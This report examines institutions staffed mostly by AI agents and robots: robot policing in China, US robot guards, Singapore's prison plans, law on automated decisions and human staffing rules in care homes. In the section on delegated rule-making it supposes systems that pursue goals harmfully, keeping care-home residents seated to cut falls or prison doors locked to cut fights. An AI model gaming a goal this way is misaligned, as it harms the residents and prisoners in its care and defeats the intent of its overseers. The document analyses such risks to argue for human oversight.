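# Institutions Staffed Mostly by AI: Authority, Staffing Ratios and Accountability in Care and Security

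## What a machine-staffed institution is, and what exists today

A machine-staffed institution is an organisation with duties of care or powers of coercion in which most of the staff are AI agents or robots. It might be a care home, a hospital, a benefit office, a police force or a prison. No country is publicly known to run one at scale, but robots already direct traffic and patrol streets in Chinese cities. US businesses and city councils have tried robot guards, and Singapore plans to use humanoid robots in its prisons. Such institutions raise the practical questions of which decisions about people a machine may make, how many humans must work alongside it, and who is accountable when a resident or prisoner comes to harm.

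Care and security belong together, despite their different purposes, because the people subject to them can rarely go elsewhere. A resident with dementia cannot shop around for a better home, a prisoner cannot leave, and someone whose benefit payments stop has only one office to turn to. In most trades, bad service drives customers away and the owner notices the lost income. That signal is faint in a care home and absent in a prison. Complaints are a poor substitute, because the person who complains still depends on the same staff that evening, and some residents cannot speak for themselves.

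The degree of dependence varies, though. A pedestrian who dislikes a patrol robot can cross the road. Nearly all the security robots now in use deal with people who can avoid them this easily, which limits what we can learn from their record about a prison wing or a dementia ward.

### Terms and ratios

An AI agent is software that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Given a backlog of claims, an agent in a benefit office might request missing documents, compare them with tax records, work out an award and send the letter. In this report, an android is a human-shaped, AI-run robot that does a staff member's job. Most robots in use are not androids. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of single-purpose industrial robots at around 5 million. They report that makers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024,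 with a projected 82,000 for 2026.

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's health, liberty, income, home or bodily safety. Giving a sedative is consequential, but choosing the colour of a blanket is not. Circumstances can make a routine task consequential, such as fetching a glass of water for a resident who has trouble swallowing. A reserved decision is a consequential decision that only a named human may take.

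People often mean different things by "the ratio of robots to staff", so it helps to distinguish three numbers. The headcount ratio is the number of machine staff divided by the number of human staff employed. The human staffing level is the number of human staff per person in care or custody. The supervision ratio is the number of machines for which one human on duty is responsible. Take a care home with 60 residents, 45 robots and 15 human employees, three of whom work on a given night. Its headcount ratio is 3, its human staffing level is one to four, and its supervision ratio that night is 15. If the owner buys another 45 robots, the headcount ratio doubles to 6 and the night supervision ratio to 30, but the human staffing level does not change. The human staffing level matters to a resident who wants a person to talk to, while the supervision ratio has far more effect on whether anyone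 notices a robot stuck in a doorway at 3 a.m.

Any headcount also needs a rule about what counts as one machine. The robots in Khaleej Times' *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots, plans to expand AI use further* (2026) are office programs that carry out repetitive tasks. A police force that counted such programs as staff could double its ratio of machines to people with a few weeks of programming, without changing how it polices the streets. The sensible rule is to count a machine only if it does the job of a member of staff.

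People control these machines in two basic ways. A person either approves each action before it happens (a human "in the loop") or watches the machines act and can step in (a human "on the loop"). The difference matters when that person is tired, distracted or away from the desk. Work that needs approval then stops, which is safe when the task is issuing a fine but could be fatal when a resident is choking, while work that is only watched continues, mistakes included. Requiring approval also holds every machine to the pace of the person who signs off, so almost every large deployment so far relies on watching.

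### Robots on police duty

A robot is on working duty when it does a task on an ordinary day that a staff member would otherwise do. A demonstration is an event held to show the robot. News coverage of police robots often doesn't distinguish between the two.

Traffic control is the clearest case of robots already on regular duty. The city of Hangzhou in eastern China has had 15 wheeled traffic robots at its junctions since May 2026, according to The Standard's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters dispatch. They work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, making the standard police gestures in time with the lights. They use cameras and radar to detect riders without helmets, cars over the stop line and pedestrians who cross on red, and give offenders a spoken warning. The robots carry no guns and have no power of arrest, and traffic-police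 teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The maker, SUPCON, claims that the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings, that monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line offences have fallen by over 40%, and that recognition accuracy is above 95%. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not comment.

If the accuracy figure is right, and means that at most five warnings in a hundred were mistaken, then up to 8,500 people received a polite warning they did not deserve. Few people much mind a mistaken warning, so a machine this accurate can do the job, but a hospital that made errors at the same rate when handing out medicines would be shut down.

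Traffic robots have spread quickly in China. Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) described a humanoid on a traffic island in Wuhu and a mixed team of robots that has patrolled Chengdu beside human officers since June 2025. By August 2026, more than 20 cities had traffic-police robots, according to 赵 and 何's *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (2026). In Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, one directs vehicles at a busy junction with no human traffic police on site, according to the Shenzhen government's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026).

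Longgang also has the deployment that comes nearest to a machine-staffed institution, at least by name. In July 2026 the police of its Bantian area put a "robot police station" into operational use. 解 and 全 (2026), in *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同*, list its equipment as humanoid, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones, driverless patrol cars, smart glasses and smart police cars. The machines patrol, flag unusual behaviour, receive emergency calls and help to look for missing people. Human commanders inside the station watch the machines' images on a large screen, make the decisions and give the orders. The station is therefore an ordinary one that uses machines mainly to observe, and people keep the authority. 解 and 全 don't give the number of machines or officers, so readers cannot calculate any of the three ratios from their account.

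Foreign media picked up the story in September, with some confusion. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) drew partly on social media posts and linked Bantian with a humanoid 1.38 metres tall and about 40 kilograms in weight. Those are the measurements of the PM01, made by the Shenzhen firm EngineAI. EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) had already shown a PM01 outside a shopping mall in a different district, Nanshan, in February 2025. Bantian may well own the same model, but a photograph of a humanoid beside a police officer is weak evidence of what either does all day. The clearest example is a street patrol on 30 April 2026, when EngineAI's larger T800 joined special police and residents stopped to look. 广州日报's *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* (2026) credits the T800 with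 running, combat manoeuvres and spinning kicks, none of which a patrol calls for, so the event was close to a demonstration.

Elsewhere the duties have begun to go beyond warnings. In Shenzhen's Futian district, traffic police have combined drones, driverless vehicles, robots and robot dogs into one unit. *从单一装备到“成建制战队”，深圳交警正式启用“机警战队”* (覃, 2026) describes vehicles and robot dogs that automatically identify and record offences, and drones that gather evidence from the air. It does not explain who checks a record before a penalty follows. In Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing, robots have patrolled the corridors of an apartment block since September 2026. They look for loitering, stalking, fights and blocked fire exits, and send the evidence straight to a command centre, according to 新华网's *浙江上虞公安具身智能警务场景投用* (2026), which was written by the district's own publicity office. Residents have less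 room to avoid a robot in a corridor than pedestrians have on a street.

Officials in China and elsewhere insist that such machines assist officers and do not replace them. That is compatible with the Shangyu police's statement that the biggest change was freeing officers from routine patrols. The machines replace hours of officers' work, and so far the police have put those hours to other uses. Only one fleet has figures that allow even a rough staffing ratio. The Beijing government's *Robot Dogs Quadruple Efficiency in Road Patrols!* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a development zone in the city had 18 driverless patrol vehicles and two robot dogs alongside 15 crewed patrol cars. That is 20 machines to 15 crewed cars, or fewer than one machine per officer if each car carries two officers.

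### Robot guards in the United States

The United States has used security robots for longer and with less success. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope, a Californian maker of wheeled patrol robots, had most of the contracts and most of the cancellations.

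Thirteen out of 21 is not a failure rate, since pilots are supposed to end, some contract holders never replied to the reporters, and Salem, Oregon, stopped its three-month trial because it had no more money for robot security. Individual cases are more informative. In a one-month test at San Antonio's airport in 2024, a robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way, and was slow to respond to a door alarm. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot after less than ten months. Its robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. The contract cost just over $128,000 for two machines, but the city deployed only one, according to WHIO-TV's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs*.

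A quiet patrol log could also mean that the robot scared offenders off, or that the place had no crime anyway. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whom Proof News interviewed, accepts that the robots may deter some crime but calls them a form of security theatre. Knightscope has bought a company that employs human guards and now sells guards and robots together.

These programmes ended because a customer with a lease could decline to renew it. In a care home or a prison, the customer is the owner or the ministry. That customer would have no reason to cancel the lease on a robot that served residents badly but saved money.

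### Prisons, hospitals and care homes

Closed institutions so far have mainly plans and prototypes. Singapore has the most definite plan. Sun (2026) reports in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* that the "Home Team", which comprises the police, prison, civil defence and related services, is to have AI-driven humanoids working beside its officers in real operations by that year. Possible tasks include handling hazardous materials, investigating after explosions, resupplying ambulances, checking prison yards and searching cells. Edwin Tong, the minister who opened the development centre on 30 September 2026, said the aim was to support officers, not replace them. Robots would do routine, heavy or dangerous work, and officers would do work that needs empathy and judgement. Visitors to the opening saw mock exercises.

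That division will be hard to keep, as cell searches show. Lifting a mattress is routine, but deciding that the object underneath is contraband can lead to a prisoner losing privileges or serving more time. The machine that lifts the mattress also produces the evidence for that decision.

Narrower care robots, such as those in Japanese nursing homes, have been in use for years, but androids that nurse people are still at the demonstration stage. At a product launch in July 2026, the Shenzhen firm Zuowei Technology presented two humanoids that can pour water, cover a person with a blanket and help with personal hygiene, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua company unveils humanoid caregiving robots* (2026). Reliability is the main obstacle. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. They imagine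 a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry trays and laundry so that the human staff can sit with residents, though this depends on the owner keeping those staff.

Polling suggests that people would be reluctant to accept such care. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports growing support for robots in workplaces but low trust in them for jobs that call for empathy, with differences by age and region. Most people say no to the idea of a robot carer, but this is thin evidence, because "most" could mean 51% or 90% and the answer must depend on the alternative. Someone who has waited an hour for help to reach the toilet might accept a robot that someone picturing a kind nurse would refuse. Claims of enthusiasm deserve at least as much suspicion. Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) called public reaction to a Bantian traffic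 robot "overwhelmingly positive" but quoted only one internet user.

### An imagined city

No real example is large enough to test the arguments on, so this report uses an invented city with fixed numbers. The city has 10,000 people in residential care and 2,000 in custody, and its care homes and prisons have a staff of 9,500 androids and 500 humans.

There are 19 androids for every human employee, and one human employee for every 24 people in care or custody. Because the 500 human employees work in shifts, far fewer are on duty at any moment, and each answers for many more than 19 androids. If the humans are split in proportion to the people they look after, about 417 work in care and 83 in the prisons, and those 83 have to cover nights, holidays and sick leave. If each android makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability, together they would make 950,000 mistakes a day, or 950 with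 99.999% reliability. Most would be minor, such as dropping a spoon, but some could happen while an android is lifting someone out of bed or locking a door.

No real case of this scale has come to light. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang charts new AI governance path for non-standard urban scenarios* (2026) describes a test of patrol robots, street-cleaning robots and drones under a single AI model for urban management in one Longgang subdistrict, but these machines look after streets. The supply of androids is no longer an obvious barrier. The city would have needed almost four times the world's humanoid shipments of 2024, but less than an eighth of the 82,000 projected for 2026. Forecasts vary widely. Morgan Stanley projected only 28,000 sales for 2026 in China, which accounted for 90% of shipments in 2025, and the city's order would be about a third of that.

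## Which decisions over people a machine may take

The owner of the imagined city's homes and prisons can let its androids do five things: carry out tasks, give advice, make decisions, use force and make rules. These call for very different amounts of caution, but "the androids run the night shift" could describe any of them.

A task is work whose purpose and limits a person has already set, such as changing the sheets in a care home or carrying meals to prison cells. Advice is a recommendation that a person can reject, for example that a resident who has barely eaten for three days should see a doctor, or that a prisoner may be at risk of self-harm. A decision settles what happens to someone, as when an android halves a resident's dose of sleeping pills or moves a prisoner to another wing. Force is physical power over someone who doesn't consent, such as holding a resident's arms during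 a wash or pinning a prisoner to the floor. A rule settles a whole class of cases in advance, for example that residents who have fallen twice may no longer walk alone in the garden, or that a prisoner who returns late from the exercise yard twice loses a week of visits.

In practice these overlap. Washing a resident is a task, but if she pushes the android's arm away and it carries on, it is using force. Advice can also become a decision. *Decision making machines* (Cornerstone Barristers, 2026), a set of slides for public lawyers, lists decision support, triage and full automation as the forms of automated decision-making. Triage means sorting cases so that people look at some later than others, or not at all. Suppose ten call bells ring at 3 a.m. and an android ranks them for the one nurse on duty. The ranking is only advice, but in effect the android has decided that the tenth resident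 will wait. British departments have sorted people in similar ways. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, mentions a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings and an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which benefit claims to investigate.

The form of the advice matters too. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. A nurse who sees only a score of 8 out of 10 has no reasoning to question, but she can check a paragraph that attributes a resident's dizziness to a new drug.

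Rule-making is the easiest of the five to hand over by accident, because it looks like setting up software. When programmers write rules into code, discretion moves from the officials who handled individual cases into the program. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may unintentionally penalise women on maternity leave.

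Some systems also choose their own intermediate goals. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) imagines a city whose management platform does this. It sends more police patrols to neighbourhoods with more recorded incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the new records seem to justify the patrols. In a care home, the owner might instruct the system to reduce falls. The surest way to do that is to keep residents in their chairs, so they could lose their walks in the garden without any person having decided it. A system told to reduce fights in a prison could keep the cell doors locked for longer. A person therefore has to choose the goal and what the machine may sacrifice to reach it, even if every action that follows is only a task.

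### Whether the law allows a machine to decide

When a statute gives a person a power, that person must take the decision unless the law allows delegation, as Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains. British ministers have too much work to take every decision themselves, so the courts recognise the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case. Under this principle, an official who decides in the minister's name is not a delegate. Illingworth's *Medieval institutions* describes the official as the minister's "alter ego", whose decision is constitutionally the minister's own.

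Whether a machine could be a minister's alter ego is an open question. In a lecture, Sales warned government lawyers not to assume that it could, or that a statute letting a minister delegate to another person also covers an automated system. Parliament was rarely thinking about machines when it passed these laws. The lecture is not binding, but a prison service that put androids in charge of segregation now would risk the courts later ruling against it. Carltona concerns ministers and their departments, so the owner of a private care home could not rely on it.

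The use of AI in decisions over people is least doubtful when an official makes the decision with AI as an aid. It is more doubtful when the official only oversees the process and takes no part in individual cases, because this arguably changes the nature of the decision. People mostly just monitor today's robot fleets, so the same doubt would apply if the robots began making such decisions.

Putting a person's name on each decision is not enough. Courts already object when an official acts as a "rubber stamp" for someone else's advice. In Sales's view, a public body could lawfully rely on an automated system if its human decision-maker exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and had considered all the relevant data. A nurse who approves 200 medication changes in an hour has 18 seconds for each and would struggle to meet that test.

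British officials with discretion may follow a policy, but they must be willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. Sales thinks that courts may therefore rule out automated systems for decisions that need case-by-case judgement, and that it is safer to have the machine flag concerns for a person to consider. He doesn't treat every firm rule as suspect, because consistency also has legal value.

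Some decisions also require reasons. In a case about how long a prisoner must serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". An AI agent can write fluent reasons on request, but courts already distrust reasons that human officials write after making a decision.

The Federal Court of Australia addressed what counts as a decision more directly in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a dispute about a tax letter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template, and a computer generated and sent a letter that the officer had not read. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed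 the money and paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel more than a small part of the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the office.

Those two judges accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision, and the office remained free to decide against Pintarich later. The requirement for a human mind meant that the tax office was not bound by its own letter, although one might expect such a requirement to protect the public from machines. This cost Pintarich up to $318,000, the difference between his original debt and the lump sum.

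The same thing could happen on a prison wing. An android tells a prisoner that he has earned a move to a more open wing, so he gives up his job in the workshop. The governor then explains that no human decided to move him. However, the rule might also help a prisoner whom a machine had put in segregation, since there would be no valid decision to confine him there, but he would have to reach a court first.

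Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the expectation of a human mental process was becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown whatever their computers sent out. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, likewise argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision". Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

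Pintarich's case involved a template and an officer who had meant something else, so it doesn't settle the status of a system that an agency deliberately sets up to make decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) still listed whether a decision requires human cognition among the novel questions in this field. A legislature can answer that question by statute, and Kerr cited a 2011 Australian law that lets a computer program make decisions about business names. Locking someone in a cell is a far more serious decision than registering a business name, however, and in some countries the constitution limits the powers that a legislature may give away.

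### The Israeli ruling on private prisons

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised one privately run prison, near Beersheba, for up to 800 inmates. The law allowed the company's staff to isolate an inmate for up to 48 hours, use reasonable force in a search, inspect inmates' naked bodies and use firearms to prevent an escape. The Supreme Court of Israel struck the law down by eight votes to one in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009).

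The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, held that transferring power to the company was itself the violation. The court did not find that the company would treat prisoners worse, a fear she considered reasonable but unproven, and she assumed for the sake of argument that conditions would be the same as in a state prison. She reasoned that imprisonment is legitimate only if it serves an essential public interest, and a company acts mainly for profit. In her view, private imprisonment also offends prisoners' dignity because their confinement becomes a means of making money. State supervision of the company could not fix either problem.

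If androids replace the company, the argument about profit largely no longer applies, because a prison service that owned its androids and set their aims would still be acting for the public. Beinisch quotes a passage from Thomas Hobbes that compares public officers to the hands of a natural body, a description that fits an obedient machine fairly well. But a private manufacturer would probably supply both the city's androids and their software. If it worried about lawsuits over fights between prisoners, it could tune its model to isolate people early, and commercial motives would again influence how prisoners are treated.

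Another part of the judgment applies much better to machines. The company argued that the state was merely using its help, as it might use a caterer's. Beinisch rejected this because guards constantly exercise discretion. They must respond to unexpected situations at once, so a supervisor can check their decisions only afterwards. The same is true of an android guarding a prison landing, even if a minister calls it "equipment".

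The court also appealed to what imprisonment means to society. Beinisch quoted the American scholar John DiIulio, who describes prison as the coercion of "some citizens by others" in the name of the offended public. An android is not a citizen, so on this view even a well-run, publicly owned machine prison would lack citizens to do the coercing. But social meanings vary and can change, and a prisoner might well find an inspection of his naked body less humiliating if no human was looking.

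The court's reasoning is harder to apply to care homes. The state and the company pointed out that private nursing and psychiatric institutions already had full control over their residents' lives. The court did not rule on these institutions, but Beinisch thought they were less closely tied to the state's sovereign functions and infringed rights less than prisons did. That is true of most residents, but it is less obvious for someone with dementia behind a locked door, who has committed no offence and has no release date.

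Edmond Levy, the dissenting judge, thought that the state had exchanged its powers for supervisory ones and that the court should have waited to see how the prison performed. Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, calls the majority's analysis "profoundly non-empirical". Dozens of other countries have private prisons, so the ruling hardly reflects a universal principle. It is useful here mainly for the idea that who holds power over a prisoner can matter even if his treatment stays the same.

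### The argument for a human decision-maker

Put as a series of steps, the case for keeping coercion in human hands runs as follows:

1. To hold, lock up or sedate people against their will is to wrong them, unless there is a good enough reason.
2. The reason has to apply to this person at this moment. A rule that is right for most people is not enough.
3. To find out whether it applies takes judgement, which includes listening to the person and being ready to make an exception.
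4. Whoever makes that judgement must answer for it, by giving their own reasons and facing the consequences if the reasons are bad.
5. A machine cannot answer for anything in this sense.
6. A human therefore has to make the judgement.

Coercion needs a good reason, and that reason has to keep applying after the trial because, as Beinisch observes, the prison restricts an inmate's liberty anew each day. Sales notes that an algorithm may have to assess someone with relevant circumstances that its training did not cover. He also doubts that AI can yet judge whether someone is a "danger to the community".

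That doubt may not last, because any argument that relies on the poor judgement of machines gets weaker as they improve. Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria to every case, which fits a benefits calculator better than a current AI agent that can read a prisoner's letter and ask him questions about it. The requirement that someone answer for a decision is less affected by such improvement, because a more accurate model still has no career to lose. Bateman (2019) observes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that public law by default attributes the exercise of statutory powers to a human who bears political and social responsibility.

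The final step of the argument is the weakest. Even if a human must answer for coercion, it doesn't follow that a human must take each decision. A governor could approve the system, study its results and answer for all of them. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) comes close to this position. It presents machine learning as "just like any other machine", compatible with existing law and useful when responsible officials deploy it appropriately.

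For many decisions, such as meal schedules, a manager can answer for the results without having reviewed each decision. But suppose a system has put 400 prisoners in isolation and one of them asks why. The governor can explain why the prison bought the system, but not why it isolated this man. If he deserves a reason specific to him, a person must have considered his case before he was isolated.

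The argument is also limited to the judgement that coercion is warranted, and some situations leave no time for that judgement. An android that sees a resident about to hit another with a walking stick has perhaps two seconds to act. A person can still write a standing order in advance that lets the android hold the stick, limits how long it may do so, and specifies whom it must call. This keeps the machine's discretion small.

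### If the machine is more accurate

Suppose human officers in the city's prisons wrongly put 100 people in solitary confinement each year, and a machine would wrongly put only 40 there. Requiring human officers would then wrongly put 60 more people in solitary each year, and anyone who defends the requirement should be able to explain it to them.

The supposition is plausible. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, cites a claim that an automated tool predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced police officers. In his later lecture he cites research in which doctors read heart scans more accurately with AI. He adds that people sometimes decide on a whim without noticing, and that a machine can compare a new case with thousands of old ones, which no official can do. Consistency would benefit prisoners, who see every day how differently two officers apply the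 same rule.

Doctors who use AI get advice from it but still make the decisions. A prediction of reoffending is also only one input to a decision. A 30% chance that a prisoner will attack someone doesn't settle whether to isolate him, because that also depends on how much harm we accept to a man who may be peaceful in order to protect others.

Defenders of human decisions have three main replies, one of which appeals to dignity. Sales points out that systems that predict people's behaviour from their past treat them as if they could not change, and the Israeli court held that giving power to the wrong holder violates dignity whatever the results. I find it hard to believe that this outweighs 60 needless spells in solitary, and most of the 60 prisoners would presumably agree. Dignity can settle the choice when humans and machines decide equally well, or justify a small loss of accuracy.

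The reply from discretion is stronger. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, and many of these decisions have none. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) notes that he has defended a strong role for equity and mercy in the courts. If an officer shows mercy by sparing a grieving prisoner a punishment that the rules allow, an accuracy score might count that as an error. Even where a right answer exists, the records may not show it. If the machine isolates a man because it predicts that he will be violent, nobody finds out whether he would have been. No real prison could be confident of a figure like the 40 wrongful confinements in the example.

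The right to be heard matters partly because it improves decisions. The prisoner may know something that is not in his file, for instance that the "weapon" in his cell is part of a broken radio. Sales also sees value in being listened to by a fellow human being. But a machine could listen for an hour at 3 a.m., when a tired officer would spare two minutes. The machine should therefore take down the full account, and the officer should read it and speak to the prisoner.

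Together, these replies justify a human decision-maker where the answer depends on weighing a person's circumstances. They are much weaker support for one where there is an agreed right answer, such as whether two drugs are dangerous in combination. If a machine is clearly better at spotting dangerous combinations, a care home that ignores its warnings out of respect for human judgement will harm residents.

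### Eight decisions in the imagined city

The city can sort decisions by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is, and how much discretion the decision requires. It should reserve a decision for a named human if a mistake would be grave and the decision is either hard to reverse or heavily dependent on discretion. A machine may still take such a decision in an emergency if waiting for a human would cause the harm, but a human should have written its instructions beforehand and should take over as soon as possible.

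| Decision | Gravity | Reversibility | Time available | Need for discretion | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which call bell to answer first | Usually low, occasionally fatal | A late visit is usually harmless | Seconds | Low | Machine, using priorities set by a human |
| Calling an ambulance | High if no one calls | Easy to cancel | Minutes | Low | Machine; any human may also call |
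| Changing medication | High | Depends on the drug | Usually hours | Medium to high | Reserved; machine may delay a suspect dose briefly and call a clinician |
| Moving a resident to another home | High | Partial; distress and lost friendships may remain | Days or weeks | High | Reserved |
| Physical restraint | High | Injuries may be permanent | Seconds to minutes | High | Reserved, except a brief hold to prevent immediate injury under a standing order |
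| Searching a cell | Medium; a find may lead to punishment | The search, mostly; a punishment, only partly | Usually hours | Low for the search, high for judging a find | Machine may search on a human's order; judging the find is reserved |
| Solitary confinement | High | No one can give back the lost days | Minutes to hours | High | Reserved, including every extension |
| Recommending for or against early release | High | Partial; a later review cannot restore lost time | Weeks | High | Reserved |

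How serious a decision is doesn't alone determine whether a machine may take it. Failing to call an ambulance could be fatal, but the machine should still be the one to call it, because a needless ambulance does far less harm than a late one. Medication is less clear-cut, because holding back a suspect painkiller for ten minutes is usually safe, but delaying an emergency injection could kill. Clinicians would therefore have to list the drugs that the machine may never delay.

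A parole board decides on early release, so a recommendation to it is formally only advice. The recommendation is still on the reserved list because the board may never meet the prisoner on his wing and has to rely on people who do. Reserving decisions on solitary confinement has a loose precedent, since even the Israeli law that the court struck down did not let the company's staff extend an inmate's isolation beyond 48 hours or conduct disciplinary hearings.

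Decisions reserved for humans take up staff time. If each of the city's 10,000 residents needs one change of medication a month, and 20 of the 417 human care staff are clinicians who can approve it, each clinician must make 500 decisions a month, or about 25 per working day. At 15 minutes each, these take more than six hours a day. The city would have to hire more clinicians or let the machines handle trivial changes, such as replacing a tablet with the same dose of the same drug in liquid form.

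## How many human staff people in care or custody need

Residents need people to approve medication changes, but also to do work that no list of decisions covers, such as noticing that a resident has stopped finishing her meals or sitting with her after an upsetting phone call. Governments can protect this work by setting a legal minimum for human staffing. Japan requires at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care, counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

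Regulators count staff because it is easy to do. An inspector can check a rota in an hour, but the records may not show that a resident spent the weekend in a wet bed. Owners also have a lasting incentive to understaff. Japan's government sets the fees for insured care, so a home earns little extra by providing better care, and wages are the obvious cost to cut. A home that breaches the staffing minimum loses 30% of those fees, according to the Japanese health ministry's paper of 9 July 2026 on private care homes.

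The cut is a harsh penalty. In a ministry committee paper of March 2026, operators argue that it dates from a time when replacements were easier to find, that it could bankrupt a home, and that they need three or four months' grace. A ministry notice of 8 May 2026 now lets day-care centres defer the cut once a year after an unforeseeable shortfall, provided that they report it and show that they are advertising the job. Staffing minimums cannot create workers, and closing every understaffed home would leave the residents with nowhere to live.

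A minimum also doesn't indicate the right number of staff. Japan's special nursing homes, non-profit homes for people who need a lot of care, must also have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. They average one for every 2.2 residents in older buildings and one for every 1.9 in homes with small living units, according to the ministry's companion paper on special nursing homes. Most managers evidently find three residents per worker too many.

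### What more staff do for residents

Some of the best recent evidence concerns pressure ulcers, wounds caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* used surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes from 2020, 2022 and 2024, and adjusted for each home's features and its residents' needs. Homes with more full-time-equivalent care staff per resident reported fewer ulcers. One additional full-time equivalent was associated with 2.74 fewer ulcers (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.89), and the association remained after further adjustment for staff turnover.

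How much this matters depends on what "one additional" means. If it means one more worker in the building, a home with 90 residents that cut its staff from 30 to 27 might expect about eight more ulcers. If it means one more worker per resident, the same cut would add about a tenth of an ulcer. The study measures staff per resident, which favours the second reading. The link also may not be causal, since a good manager may both keep her staff and make sure they turn residents on time.

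Turning residents on time doesn't always prevent pressure ulcers. *Two-Hourly Repositioning for Prevention of Pressure Ulcers in the Elderly* (Sharp, Schulz Moore and McLaws, 2019) examined the records of 80 residents from eight Australian homes. Staff had identified 73 as at risk and turned them every two hours, day and night, but 25 of the 73 still died with at least one ulcer. An android could keep to the same schedule without ever being late, so pressure ulcers may be among the harms for which machine hours can most easily replace human hours. A home that did well on ulcers could therefore still have too few human staff for residents' other needs.

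The Japanese surveys, however, found no significant link between staffing and physical restraint. This is surprising, because restraint saves staff the work of watching someone. *Physical restraint of dementia patients in acute care hospitals*, a Japanese study, attributes restraint in hospitals partly to a lack of staff to watch patients who might fall or pull out a tube.

How a nursing home treats its staff may matter more than how many it employs. Cho and Min (2024), in *Use of physical restraints on older adults in South Korean nursing homes*, analysed data from 190 nurses in 62 homes and found a restraint rate of 79.5%. The odds of restraint were about 91% lower where nurses had a better work environment. They were almost ten times as high in homes owned by corporations as in those owned by local governments, although the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 65, so the true figure could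 be far smaller. If a home restrains residents largely out of habit, hiring more staff won't end the practice, and neither will buying androids that follow the home's instructions.

The effect of staffing on violence is harder to measure in prisons. Governors send extra officers to violent wings, which can make it look as if officers cause violence. Officers also resign from violent prisons, which can make shortages look more harmful than they are. And a wing may have few assaults only because it has too few officers to let prisoners out of their cells. A minimum staffing level for prisons should therefore come with a minimum number of hours outside the cell. Otherwise, the owner of the imagined city's prisons could report a fall in violence after keeping 2,000 people in their cells all day and having androids deliver their meals.

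### Japan's 0.9 rule

Since 2024, Japan has let some care homes replace a small part of their human staffing with technology. A home that qualifies needs only 0.9 staff for every three residents who need care, so a home with 90 such residents can employ 27 people instead of 30. Yokohama's training slides for operators still listed the rule in June 2026. The rule covers a class of mostly private homes, which numbered almost 6,400 in April 2025. Their residents need less help than those in special nursing homes, averaging 2.70 on Japan's five-level scale of care needs, compared with 3.92.

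The rule had a precedent in night staffing. In 2021, the government reduced the night minimum for older-type special nursing homes with a sensor at every bed, according to the health ministry's (厚生労働省) draft *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案* (2023). A home with 81 to 100 residents could cut its night staff from four to an average of 3.2, but any home with more than 60 residents had to keep at least two people on duty at all times.

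The idea for the 0.9 rule came from the care operator SOMPO Care, which in December 2021 asked a government panel on deregulation to permit lower staffing in homes that used technology well. According to a December 2023 briefing by the panel's secretariat, the company then tried having machines turn residents whom staff had turned by hand every two hours, using bathing equipment that let one worker do a job that had needed two, and having assistants take over bed-making and meal trays. The company was to use some of the time saved to improve care.

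The pilots reduced staffing modestly. In 12 homes run by one company, the average rose from 2.49 to 2.88 residents per staff member. In five homes run by three companies, it rose from 2.73 to 2.86. Only six of the 17 homes ended below the ordinary minimum of one staff member per three residents. The government's new rule allows 3.33 residents per staff member, slightly more than the 3.30 in the most thinly staffed home at the end of pilots that lasted about two to five months.

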